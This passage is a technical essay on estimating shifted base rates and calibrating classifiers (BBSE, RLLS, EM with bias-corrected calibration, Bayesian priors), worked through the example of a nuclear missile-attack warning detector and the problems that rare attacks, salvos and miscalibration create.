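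An uncalibrated detector gives wrong probabilities for individual events even with a perfect estimate of the base rate. Lipton and colleagues avoid adjusting the old probabilities by retraining the classifier with each training example weighted by w(y). Vucetic and Obradovic, in *Classification on Data with Biased Class Distribution*, offer both options, adjusting the outputs of a classifier that gives probabilities or retraining it on resampled data. A warning centre could hardly retrain and retest an attack detector during a crisis, so it would have to multiply the old probabilities by w(y), which requires them to be calibrated.

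### The error bound

Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error in the estimated weights. With n labelled source events, m unlabelled target events and k classes, the bound is

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C₀ / σ²) × ( ‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m ),

where C₀ is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. It holds with probability close to 1 when both datasets are large, provided that n exceeds 80 log n / σ².

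The singular value σ measures how close the matrix is to being non-invertible. When σ is near zero, very different base rates produce almost the same flag rates, so a little noise in the flags can change the estimate greatly. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class in the source data, which is 0.5 for two balanced classes. For the poor detector above, trained on balanced data, σ is about 0.2, which makes the bound about 6.5 times larger than the perfect classifier's. A rare class in the training data increases the bound far more. A perfect classifier trained with one positive case in 1,000 has a σ of 0.001, so its bound is 250,000 times larger than in the balanced case. The condition on n would require more than a billion labelled cases, compared with about 2,500 for balanced classes.

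The size of the true weights, ‖w‖, reflects how far the base rates have moved. It multiplies the source-data term because a large weight magnifies any error in the confusion matrix. If half the detector's training examples are attacks, neither weight can exceed 2, but if only one in a million is an attack, a crisis rate of one in a hundred gives attacks a weight of 10,000. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise developers to balance the classes when they can choose their labelled examples. Developers who simulate their attacks can do this easily.

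The remaining terms shrink as the datasets grow, but the bound is on the squared error, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. The two datasets can't replace each other. The builders could use simulation to make n as large as they liked, but the term in m would not shrink, because only real events during the crisis can reduce it.

### Impossible estimates

Random variation can push the flag rate below f, which makes BBSE return a negative base rate. If the clinic's predictor flagged nobody in a quiet week, the formula would estimate that −0.07% of patients had pneumonia. The estimate can also exceed 1. Vucetic and Obradovic describe a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each class but assigns 90% of new cases to one of them. For this classifier, the formula gives base rates of 1.17 and −0.17.

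Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining, because a negative weight would reward the classifier for getting that class wrong. Vucetic and Obradovic resample their data many times to estimate the base rate and discard every resample that gives an impossible answer. Both remedies introduce some bias. For example, estimates clipped at zero are too high when averaged over many small batches, because clipping removes errors in only one direction.

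If an attack detector directly uses a single batch's clipped estimate, the attack weight of zero makes the corrected probability of attack zero for every event, however strong the sensor data. A clipped estimate is therefore unsafe as a prior when attacks are rare enough for the flag rate to fall below f by chance.

### Testing for a shift before correcting

Under the three assumptions, the distribution of a detector's verdicts changes if and only if the base rates change. Comparing the detector's outputs on source and target data with a standard two-sample test, such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, therefore tests for label shift. Comparing outputs instead of raw data helps because two-sample tests lose power quickly as dimensions increase, and the outputs have one dimension while the raw data may have thousands.

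Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST. They split the training images into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 each, deleted a fraction of the fives from the first two, and compared a small neural network's outputs on the validation and test sets. With no fives deleted, the statistical test on these outputs raised false alarms only at its nominal rate. With half of them deleted, it detected the shift more often than a leading kernel test on the raw images, and training the network further made it more sensitive.

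Lipton and colleagues, like Saerens and colleagues, advise testing for a shift before correcting when base rates change only occasionally. If half of an attack detector's training examples were attacks, the data it sees in use would always differ from its training data, so its operators would have to compare crisis outputs with peacetime outputs instead. This test can also react to a change in signatures, as Lipton and colleagues note, and so can the likelihood-ratio test for EM.

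### Experiments on digits and photographs

Lipton and colleagues tested the accuracy of the weights on MNIST. They trained a network on half of the training data and used the other half to estimate the confusion matrix. The ten digits were equally common in the source data. For the target data, they drew random class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, with settings that ranged from mild to severe shifts. They compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which estimates the weights by matching the distributions of the images. BBSE's error fell faster as the dataset grew. Kernel mean matching also became too slow beyond about 8,000 images, because its computing time rises with the cube of the number of images.

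The CIFAR-10 experiments compared the corrected classifier only with an uncorrected one. One set of trials varied a single class's share from zero to 100% and spread the rest evenly among the other classes. Another used 20 sets of random class shares at each level of shift severity. Correction improved prediction overall, but on extremely small datasets BBSE did worse than the uncorrected classifier because splitting the data left too little to train the network.

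As in the tests of EM, every shift came from resampling labelled data, so the signatures could not change.

### Regularised estimation

When data are scarce, inverting an estimated confusion matrix can give wildly wrong weights. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, proposed a more cautious version called RLLS. They write the weights as w = 1 + θ, so that θ is zero when nothing has changed, and choose the θ that minimises

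‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ ‖θ‖.

Here b̂ is the verdict shares in the target data minus those in the source data. The first term rewards a good fit to the new verdicts, and the second penalises large shifts, with Δ set according to the uncertainty in the confusion matrix. A second step shrinks the estimated shift further by setting w = 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1. Unlike BBSE's, the RLLS error bound doesn't require a minimum number of source events, and it is tighter by a factor of k. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark of methods for adapting classifiers to shifted data, uses RLLS by default to estimate base rates.

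In one MNIST experiment, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues used 1,000 source images in which five of the ten digits were rare, and a target set in which all ten were equally common. The classifier did best with no correction when there were fewer than about ten target images, with a partial correction when there were between 10 and 500, and with a full correction when there were more than 1,000. RLLS beat BBSE to some degree in every setting they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but an uncorrected classifier sometimes beat both. They say they can't draw a general conclusion about real data, which usually violate the label-shift assumption.

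The base rate that RLLS shrinks towards matters for an attack detector. The second step makes the new base rate a weighted average of the old one and the estimate. Suppose that a detector trained on half attacks gets an estimate of 1%, and that λ is 0.9. The new base rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%, which raises the posterior for an event with a likelihood ratio of 99 from 0.5 to 0.86. The builders could start from the peacetime rate instead, but then a shortage of data would bias the estimate towards peacetime conditions. Either starting rate can skew the result, and with few events it largely determines the answer.

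### A confidence region for the weights

RLLS returns one set of weights with no estimate of their error. The published error bounds contain unknown constants, so nobody can compute an interval from them. Vucetic and Obradovic resampled both datasets to get approximate intervals. In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true base rates 90% of the time did so in 83% to 92% of cases.

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, give a method with an exact guarantee. Each entry in the confusion matrix is a proportion, as is each verdict's share of the new events, so a standard exact formula gives each one a confidence interval. Li and colleagues then keep every set of non-negative weights that is consistent with all the intervals at once:

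C_high w ≥ μ_low and C_low w ≤ μ_high.

If label shift holds, this region contains the true weights with at least the chosen probability, regardless of the number of events or how poorly the detector is calibrated. Linear programming, a routine optimisation technique, finds the smallest and largest value of each weight within the region.

Suppose the January clinic had 100,000 labelled X-rays, of which 100 showed pneumonia, and 10,000 new ones. At 95% confidence, the method gives a pneumonia weight between about 53 and 135, which puts the base rate between about 5.3% and 13.5%. The range is wide mostly because there are only 100 labelled pneumonia cases. If half of the labelled X-rays had shown pneumonia, the range would have been about 7% to 9.5%.

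An earlier method by Si and colleagues solved the equations with intervals in place of numbers, and could use both the high and low ends of the same interval in a single calculation. Li and colleagues prove that their own intervals are never wider than those from the earlier method. In synthetic data, the older intervals were typically about 1.2 times as long as the newer ones with two classes and almost 2,000 times as long with 200, so a detector that only separates attack from non-attack would benefit little from the newer method.

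The guarantee no longer holds if signatures change, a case that Li and colleagues test separately. The region can also be empty, meaning that no possible base rates fit the data. In that case, Li and colleagues follow BBSE's practice and set the interval for the affected class to exactly zero. This would be dangerous for an attack detector, because it would report certainty that no event was an attack. When label shift holds, a 95% region is empty at most 5% of the time, so it is better to treat an empty region as a sign that the signatures have changed.

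## What does bias-corrected calibration add?

Unlike BBSE, EM needs calibrated scores from the detector. Bias-corrected calibration uses labelled data to adjust those scores before EM is applied. In experiments that Alexandari and colleagues published in 2020, adding this step moved EM from among the least accurate methods to usually the most accurate.

### Why EM fails on miscalibrated probabilities

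Consider a detector trained on half attacks that gives only two scores: c to the events it flags and 1 − c to the rest. Suppose that it classifies a share h of each class correctly, so it is calibrated if c equals h. Garg and colleagues worked out EM's error in a case like this. In terms of the base rate, with a large batch and a true rate of q, EM's estimate is wrong by

(c − h)(1 − 2q) / (2c − 1).

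Suppose the detector is right 90% of the time but gives flagged events a score of 0.99. At a true base rate of 1%, it flags 10.8% of events, nearly all of them non-attacks. A score of 0.99 implies that it should flag only 1% of non-attacks, so EM treats most of the extra flags as attacks and estimates a base rate of 10%. If the detector were underconfident and scored flagged events at 0.8, the formula would give a negative base rate, so EM would return zero.

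The error disappears when q is one half, the training rate, so a trial on data with the training mix would not reveal it. A larger batch would not reduce it either. Garg and colleagues bound EM's error by the sum of two terms. One shrinks with the square root of the number of new events, while the other is proportional to the calibration error and does not depend on that number. They also prove that EM converges on the true base rates if the detector is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. A detector can be crude and still be calibrated, as long as its scores match the observed frequencies.

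### Why neural networks are often overconfident

Modern neural networks often fail this requirement. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measured the problem with expected calibration error. This measure sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the error was 4.9% for an old five-layer network and 16.5% for a 110-layer one, although the deeper network was more accurate. Across the paper's datasets, the error was typically between 4% and 10%.

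"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" suggests that large networks become overconfident because they can classify almost every training example correctly and then reduce their training loss further by becoming more confident. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got less accurate. The paper doesn't claim to have proved the cause. If the explanation is right, an attack detector could be especially prone to overconfidence, because simulated attacks may be easy to tell from recorded non-attacks.

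A vendor's claim that its classifier is calibrated is not enough either. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested Jev, a commercial classifier that its vendor describes as calibrated. Jev's calibration error was 9.5% on a financial-news dataset and 27.9% on a hate-speech dataset. When they changed the class shares, EM without labels reduced the error by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points respectively, but recalibration on labelled data reduced it far more.

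### Temperature, vector and bias-corrected scaling

A neural network computes a number zᵢ, called a logit, for each class i. It converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Each of the following methods leaves the network alone and adjusts its logits:

- Temperature scaling: p(i|x) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)
- Vector scaling: p(i|x) = exp(Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Wⱼzⱼ + bⱼ)
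- Bias-corrected temperature scaling: p(i|x) = exp(zᵢ/T + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T + bⱼ)

Builders choose the parameters that maximize the probability of the labels in held-out data, which the network did not train on. A temperature T above 1 makes all the probabilities less extreme. The bias bᵢ raises or lowers the probability of class i for every event, and vector scaling also gives each class its own scale Wᵢ.

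With two classes, bias-corrected temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling, a method from 1999. In terms of odds, it is

calibrated odds = eᵇ × (original odds)^(1/T),

where b is the bias for attack minus the bias for non-attack. Temperature scaling alone sets b to zero, so it can never change odds of 1 to 1. Suppose a detector's odds of attack are always three times too high. An event that scores 0.9 has odds of 9 and should have odds of 3, which requires a temperature of 2. An event that scores 0.1 has odds of 1/9 and should have odds of 1/27, which requires a temperature of two thirds. No single temperature corrects both, but a bias term that divides all odds by three does.

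Adding a bias term is the same operation as correcting for a known base rate, so it can also correct for a difference in class shares between the training data and the held-out data. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) derives a bias-only correction for this situation. Its CIFAR-10 experiments also needed scale parameters, because the network's probabilities were miscalibrated even when the class shares matched.

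When the bias terms fit the held-out labels as well as possible, the average predicted probability of each class equals that class's share of the held-out data. Temperature scaling doesn't guarantee this. On CIFAR-10, Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling's average predictions were significantly further from the true class shares than those of the two methods with bias terms.

### The four-step procedure

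Alexandari and colleagues combine calibration with EM as follows:

1. Calibrate the detector on held-out labelled data, using a method with bias terms.
2. Average the calibrated probabilities over the same held-out data, and use the result as the source base rate.
3. Run EM on the new, unlabelled events to estimate the new base rate.
4. Correct each event's probability by the ratio of the new base rate to the source base rate.

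Step 2 could instead set the source base rate by counting the labels. Suppose that 20% of the held-out events are attacks but the detector's probabilities average 30%. If EM starts from 20% and receives new events of exactly the same kind, its first average is 30%, so it estimates a shift that hasn't happened. If it starts from 30%, it stays there. The estimate of 30% is wrong, but the ratio in step 4 is 1, so the correction leaves the detector's probabilities unchanged. Alexandari and colleagues prove more generally that, with no shift and enough data, EM returns the source base rate if and only if that rate is the average prediction.

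They tested both choices of source rate on photographs of retinas, which a network graded for diabetic eye disease. With temperature scaling and a source rate from average predictions, EM improved accuracy by about two percentage points. With temperature scaling and a source rate from counted labels, EM cut accuracy by 65 points in one test and 92 in another. With bias terms, the choice made no difference, as expected when the average prediction equals the class share.

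The evidence is less clear for detectors calibrated without bias terms. Zhang and colleagues found that counted labels gave better estimates than average predictions on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Iqbal and colleagues deliberately distorted the probabilities in a simulation and found that average predictions worked at least as well as the true source rate. They also caution that EM is still not guaranteed to find the new base rate if the probabilities are miscalibrated.

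### EM against BBSE and RLLS

For the CIFAR-10 comparison, Alexandari and colleagues ran ten trials on each of ten networks. In the largest trials, they drew 8,000 held-out images for calibration and 8,000 new images with different class shares. The table gives the median squared error in the estimated weights under the strongest shift. The "soft" versions of BBSE and RLLS average the network's probabilities instead of counting its predicted classes.

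| Method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.00795 | 0.00693 | 0.00022 | 0.00020 |
| Soft BBSE | 0.00092 | 0.00091 | 0.00104 | 0.00103 |
| Soft RLLS | 0.00090 | 0.00090 | 0.00093 | 0.00091 |

Uncalibrated EM had almost nine times the error of BBSE, and temperature scaling barely helped. With bias correction, EM's error was less than a quarter of BBSE's lowest error. Since each class made up a tenth of the source data, EM's typical error in estimating a class's share fell from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.15.

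Expected calibration error would not have predicted this improvement. It was 1.0% with temperature scaling and 0.9% with bias correction, although EM's squared error differed by a factor of about 30. The usual version covers only the class the network rates most probable, whereas EM uses the probability of every class. Alexandari and colleagues found that the likelihood of held-out labels better predicted how much a calibration method would help.

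In the retina photographs, 73% of the source images showed healthy eyes. When the healthy share rose to 90%, with 1,500 images in each set, bias correction reduced EM's error from 0.057 to 0.010, compared with 0.014 for the best soft BBSE result. When the healthy share fell to 50%, EM had less than half the error of either alternative even without calibration. Bias correction hardly changed EM's estimate in that case, but it increased the gain in classification accuracy from 2.2 points to 4.6.

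RLLS was usually more accurate than EM when the calibration had no bias terms, and sometimes even when it did. On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 images, RLLS had an error of 0.073 under a mild shift, against 0.088 for bias-corrected EM. Under a strong shift, EM's error was 0.116 and RLLS's was 0.236. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, RLLS matched or very slightly outperformed bias-corrected EM when both had 4,000 held-out images, but did worse when they had fewer. In an independent test, Garg and colleagues found bias-corrected EM more accurate than both other methods at every size of shift they tried.

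The advantage was smaller in the test that most resembles a rare attack class. When Alexandari and colleagues cut one CIFAR-10 class from 10% of images to 1%, bias-corrected EM had an error of 0.00036, compared with 0.00042 for soft BBSE and RLLS. EM also did best in a synthetic two-class test by Garg and colleagues with one class at 1%, but they gave it the exact probabilities, whereas a warning centre would have only a detector's approximation to them.

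### Calibration against simulated attacks

Step 1 requires labelled attacks that were not used to train the detector, and these would also have to be simulations or test launches. According to Guo and colleagues, all such calibration methods rely on training, held-out and test data coming from the same distribution. Holding back some of the simulated attacks meets this assumption for other simulated attacks, but not for attacks in a war. If 99% of held-out events that score 0.99 are attacks, this shows only that the score is calibrated for simulated events.

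Suppose a pattern appears in 99% of simulated attacks and 1% of non-attacks. After calibration, the detector would use a likelihood ratio of 99 when the pattern is present and 1/99 when it is absent. If only half of real attacks show the pattern, the true ratios are 50 and about 1/2. The detector would then overstate the evidence for attack by a factor of about two when the pattern appears, and the evidence against attack by a factor of about 50 when it doesn't. If one event in a hundred is an attack, an event without the pattern would get a probability of 0.0001 instead of the correct 0.005.

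Mixing simulated attacks with recorded non-attacks creates another risk, because the detector could learn to recognise simulated data rather than attacks. For example, simulated plumes might have cleaner backgrounds than the recordings. Held-out simulations would have the same clean backgrounds, so the detector would appear accurate and well calibrated, yet it might score a real attack as a non-attack. Builders could reduce this risk by simulating non-attacks too, or by inserting simulated plumes into recorded backgrounds.

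Test launches avoid artificial plumes but have a labelling problem. A detector in use has to classify a test launch as a non-attack, which it is. If builders label its plume "attack" for calibration, the same plume can belong to either class, and only simulated features, such as heading and the number of missiles, can separate the classes.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes Kim and Kwon's newer method, which also uses data unrelated to the task to improve calibration on shifted data. The method might make a detector less confident about unfamiliar events, but builders can't learn from unrelated data how real attacks differ from simulated ones. They can at least check the non-attack half of the likelihood ratio against real recordings.

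### Calibration in the extreme tail

Even with a perfect simulator, very high scores would be hard to check. At a base rate of one in a million, the posterior reaches 0.5 only at a likelihood ratio of about a million. Builders would need an enormous number of non-attacks to check a ratio that large.

Suppose the held-out data contain 2,000 attacks and 2,000 non-attacks, and the detector achieves the best possible result, giving its top score to every attack and to no non-attack. With no errors in 2,000 non-attacks, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 0.15%, so we can conclude only that the likelihood ratio of a top score is above roughly 670. It could be 670 or a million, and at low base rates these give very different probabilities of attack.

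| Attack base rate | Posterior at a ratio of 670 | Posterior at a ratio of a million |
|---|---|---|
| one in a hundred | 0.87 | 0.9999 |
| one in a thousand | 0.40 | 0.999 |
| one in a million | 0.0007 | 0.5 |

To establish a ratio above a million with the same confidence, the builders would need about three million non-attacks, none with a top score. C4ISRNET reported thousands of potential missile incidents a month for the Space Force. At 5,000 a month, collecting three million would take 50 years.

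Expected calibration error can't reveal a fault in this range. For a detector trained on data that is half attacks, likelihood ratios of 99 and a million correspond to scores of 0.99 and 0.999999, which differ by less than 0.01 and fall into the same bin. Platt scaling can only extrapolate to such scores from a curve fitted mostly to less extreme events, so a small error in the temperature has a large effect. If the correct temperature is 1 and the builders estimate 1.1, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.88, a change they might never notice. But a likelihood ratio of a million becomes 285,000, and at a base rate of one in a million the posterior falls from 0.5 to 0.22.

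Overconfidence at the low end of the scale can be impossible to correct. Iqbal and colleagues point out that EM only rescales probabilities, so a class with a probability of zero stays at zero. They found that Jev sometimes gave the correct answer a probability of exactly zero. If an attack detector rounded a very small probability of attack down to zero, no increase in the base rate could raise it. Builders can avoid the rounding by storing logits instead of probabilities, but an extreme logit is as hard to check as the ratio it represents.

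Dual phenomenology would help most if the two kinds of sensor made independent errors, but their independence is also hard to check. If each sensor wrongly gave a top score to 0.15% of non-attacks, both would do so for about two in a million if their errors were independent. A few thousand held-out events could rule out a strong dependence between the sensors, but not a weak one that would still make joint errors many times more common than independence would.

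## Can a base rate be estimated when there are almost no attacks to count?

Even if attacks and non-attacks each produce the same distribution of sensor readings as in training, and the builders know their detector's error rates, EM and BBSE still have to estimate the base rate from recent events. Before an attack begins, none of those events are attacks. Experiments on these methods mostly used classes that made up at least 1% of the data, with hundreds or thousands of new cases. A warning centre would have fewer events and might need to distinguish a base rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

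### How many events there are

There are few public figures on missile events. Hayes compares hundreds of missiles in a day of war with six to 20 in a quiet shift at Buckley, but he took the lower figure from a November 2025 broadcast, not an official count. He also notes that there are no current public data on how many events the warning system detects and dismisses each day.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used American records of possible signs of attack from 1977 to 1983. Over those seven years, such signs led to 999 missile display conferences, the first step in evaluating them, with between 43 and 255 conferences a year. Six of the events went on to a threat assessment conference, the next step up, and none was an attack.

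These records are better than the data a label-shift method would have in a crisis, because we now know whether each event was an attack. Even so, they set only a loose limit on the base rate. If the events were independent, zero attacks in 999 would rule out base rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For an event with a likelihood ratio of 99, the posterior probability of an attack could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.23.

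### Counting flags among 400 events

Consider a good detector that flags 95% of attacks and 1% of non-attacks, so s = 0.95 and f = 0.01. It has seen 400 events, which would take 20 quiet shifts at 20 missiles each, or a day or two of a large conventional war. If none of the 400 was an attack, the detector will flag four of them on average. BBSE subtracts the expected false flags and divides by s − f, so the standard error of its estimate is

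√(0.01 × 0.99 / 400) / 0.94 = 0.0053.

The estimate therefore can't distinguish a base rate of zero from one of 0.005. For a detector trained on half attacks, this difference moves the posterior of an event that scored 0.99 from zero to 0.33. A single extra flag has a large effect:

| Flags among 400 events | BBSE estimate of the base rate | Posterior of an event that scored 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.0027, clipped to 0 | 0 |
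| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0027 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.0053 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.0106 | 0.52 |

If there were no attacks, about one batch in five would still contain six or more flags. If the true base rate were 0.005, about three batches in ten would contain four or fewer flags, and in those batches BBSE would rule out an attack completely.

A confidence interval would at least show how uncertain the estimate is. Four flags in 400 events give an exact 95% interval for the flag rate of 0.27% to 2.5%. With s and f known, the base rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.6%, and the posterior anywhere from zero to 0.62. Ignoring this uncertainty is risky. In a simulation with 100 source cases and 100 target cases, Li and colleagues used estimated weights to build sets of labels meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. The sets contained it less often than that, even though the weights were right on average.

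More events would help, but reducing the standard error to 0.001 takes about 11,000 events, and reducing it to one in a million takes about 11 billion. Even a perfect detector, which raises no false flags, would have too few attacks to count. If the true rate is one in a million, 400 events will almost certainly include no attack, and the smallest share above zero that the detector could flag is one in 400.

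### The alarm that raises its own prior

EM uses the likelihood ratio of each event, so it might seem to get more out of a small batch. But there is a simple condition under which its estimate is exactly zero. The log-likelihood of a base rate b is a constant plus Σₖ log(1 + b(Rₖ − 1)), where Rₖ is the likelihood ratio of event k. At b = 0 its slope is

Σₖ (Rₖ − 1).

The curve has only one peak. If its slope at zero is not positive, the curve never rises and its peak is at zero. EM therefore returns zero exactly when the average likelihood ratio of the events is at most 1.

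The likelihood ratio averages 1 across non-attacks in the long run, because the rare non-attacks that look like attacks have very high ratios and offset the many with low ones. In a single attack-free batch, the average can be above or below 1. If a pattern appears in 99% of attacks and 1% of non-attacks, about 60% of attack-free batches of 50 events would contain no event with the pattern, and EM would return a base rate of zero. The other 40% would contain at least one, and EM would return a positive base rate.

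Now take one alarm with a likelihood ratio of 99 and 50 quiet events with a ratio of 0.05 each. Without the alarm, the average ratio is 0.05 and EM returns zero. With it, the average is about 2. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives

98 / (1 + 98b) = 47.5 / (1 − 0.95b),

so b is about 0.011. At that base rate the alarm's posterior is 0.52. The alarm has raised its own prior from zero to about one in a hundred, and EM then uses this prior to judge the alarm. If the true base rate were one in a million, the correct posterior would be 0.0001.

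The result also depends heavily on how many quiet events happen to be in the batch.

| Quiet events alongside the alarm | EM's base rate | Alarm's posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.031 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| 104 or more | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same sensor data for the alarm and differs only in how far back the analyst looked. A batch of ten quiet events could come from part of one shift and a batch of 100 from about a week, yet the estimated probability of an attack is very high with the first batch and very low with the second.

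### Leaving the alarm out

Estimating the base rate from the other events and then applying it to the alarm removes the circularity. In the example, however, the other events are 50 quiet ones, for which EM estimates a base rate of zero. The alarm's posterior is then also zero, and would be even if the likelihood ratio were a million instead of 99. This method would therefore cancel the warning of an attack's first missile, however clear the sensor data.

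With several alarms, the circularity returns in another form, because each alarm's prior still depends on the others. If two alarms arrive among the 50 quiet events, each gets a prior of 0.011 from the other and a posterior of 0.52. If ten arrive, each gets a prior of 0.15 from the other nine and a posterior of 0.95. Those posteriors would be reasonable if the alarms were independent. But a patch of solar glare could produce ten false tracks in a minute, and one conventional salvo could produce ten real ones. In either case, the other nine alarms would repeat the same error and provide little evidence of how common attacks are.

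Leaving out the whole group of related alarms would again give an estimate of zero in a first attack, because every real alarm belongs to that group and the remaining events include no attacks.

### Salvos and sample size

Both methods assume that events are independent. Lipton and colleagues, for example, assume that the target cases are independent draws from one distribution. Chest X-rays of different patients are nearly independent, but missile launches often aren't, because one commander can order 50 at once.

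Dependence between events reduces the information in a batch even when no nuclear attack is under way. If the 400 events in the BBSE example were 40 conventional salvos of ten missiles each, and the detector always gave all ten missiles in a salvo the same verdict, the batch would in effect contain only 40 verdicts. The standard error would rise from 0.0053 to 0.017. The hundreds of missiles in a day of war could therefore provide far less information than the same number of independent events.

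Some research models streams of dependent cases. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses streams of images in which each image's class depends on the class of the one before, according to a table of transition probabilities. Its results still depended on the assumed prior. Dividing out the class shares of the training data gave better accuracy when the shares had changed, while assuming equal shares was better when they had not. An attack detector would also need the probability that an attack follows a non-attack, which nobody can measure because no recorded sequence of missile events contains that transition.

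### How often attacks happen and how likely one is now

A more basic difficulty is that the base rate can differ from the chance of an attack, however large the sample. In a clinic, the base rate is nearly the same as the next patient's chance of being ill. If 8.3% of January's patients have pneumonia, the next patient has about an 8.3% chance of having it, because that patient comes from the same population. Cases recur every week, and doctors can later check the estimate by reading the X-rays.

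*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) distinguishes the frequency of a type of event from the probability of a single event. Its example is the Cleveland Indians baseball team, which had won the World Series twice in 114 years, a frequency of 1.8% a year. In early 2018, oddsmakers gave the team a one-in-six chance of winning that year because it was good, which a count of past wins doesn't show.

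For nuclear war the count is even less useful. The Second World War is the only case in the 72 years that Baum and colleagues consider, which gives a frequency of one in 72 a year. They reject this as an estimate of the current rate because only one country had nuclear weapons in 1945, so it could use them without fear of nuclear retaliation. The risk also changes with political conditions, several incidents might have ended in war, and people would probably not be compiling such statistics after a war that ended civilisation.

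The attack base rate also differs from the chance that an attack is about to begin. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack tomorrow, which would involve 200 missiles, and 300 other launches are expected either way. Attacks will then make up either zero or 40% of tomorrow's events. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.4%, but no day would have a share near that, and no sample of today's launches could reveal it. EM and BBSE would be estimating a true share of zero until the attack began. With a good detector, they would soon find a share near 40%, but the missiles would already be in the air.

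A president needs to know whether there is an attack at all, but even the correct figure of 40% is only the share of missiles that belong to the attack. If there is an attack, its missiles share a cause, so their labels are all "attack". The methods instead treat each label as a separate draw, so they would assign considerable probability to some missiles in a salvo being attacks and others not.

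One way around the lack of attacks is to count earlier events that could lead to one. Baum and colleagues describe Hellman's model of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. He estimated from history that events which could start such a crisis occur 0.06 times a year, and that a third of them become a crisis. No history exists for the next two steps, from crisis to the use of a nuclear weapon and from there to full-scale war, so he gave each a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying these figures gives about one war every 200 to 5,000 years. The 25-fold range comes entirely from his judgement about the last two steps.

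### Bayesian estimates with no attacks

Maximum likelihood returns zero for a quiet batch because it has no information except the batch. A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior distribution over the base rate, which describes how plausible each value was before the new events. Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, write the result as

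p(b | events) ∝ p(b) × L(b),

where L(b) is the likelihood of the batch and p(b) is the prior distribution. They list Bayesian versions of both BBSE and EM. The output is a whole distribution, so it can show a wide range of possible base rates instead of a single doubtful figure.

For two classes, the usual prior works like imaginary cases added to the real ones. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) compares two standard priors, a flat one equivalent to one imaginary case of each class and a weakly informative one equivalent to two of each. The table shows the base-rate estimates that these and two other priors would give after 400 events, on the generous assumption that somebody has confirmed every event as a non-attack.

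| Imaginary cases in the prior | Mean base rate before | Mean base rate after | Alarm's posterior before | Alarm's posterior after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attack, 1 non-attack | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 2 attacks, 2 non-attacks | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 1 attack, 999 non-attacks | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1 attack, 999,999 non-attacks | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

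The last two columns are for an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 99. Priors that start with a low base rate end up close to it. The estimates from the first two priors fall a long way, but their final values still come from the imaginary attacks, since there were no real ones. Doubling the imaginary attacks from one to two raises the posterior probability of an attack after an alarm from 0.20 to 0.33, although both priors are meant to express near-ignorance. The 2023 paper reports the most probable base rate instead of the mean, for comparison with other methods. Under the flat prior, the most probable base rate here would be zero, the same as the maximum likelihood estimate.

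The data have little influence because a run of events without an attack is likely under any very low base rate. The chance of seeing no attacks in 400 independent events is 0.02 if the base rate is one in a hundred, 0.67 if it is one in a thousand, and 0.9996 if it is one in a million. The quiet events are good evidence against one in a hundred, but they favour one in a million over one in a thousand by a factor of only 1.5. An analyst who thought those two lower rates equally plausible beforehand would still give one in a thousand a 40% chance. The posterior probability of an attack given the alarm is 0.09 if the base rate is one in a thousand and 0.0001 if it is one in a million.

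Barrett and colleagues faced the same problem in their model of accidental war. They used a flat prior for steps that had never occurred, such as the promotion of a false alarm from a threat assessment conference to a missile attack conference. With no promotions in six conferences, the mean probability of promotion is one in eight, and with none in three conferences it would be one in five. Having fewer false alarms therefore raises the estimated danger of each one, because there is less data, even without any evidence that officers promote alarms more readily. Barrett and colleagues report that this partly offsets the benefit of reducing false alarms in their model.

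Moreo and colleagues also reduce the influence of the data when the model may be wrong, by raising the likelihood to the power 1/T. If missiles always came in salvos of ten with identical scores, T = 10 would count each salvo once, so an error repeated ten times would not be treated as ten pieces of evidence. They choose T on held-out labelled data, however, and simulated salvos would contain only the dependence their builders had put into them. A larger T also leaves the estimate closer to the prior.

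### Estimates that update as events arrive

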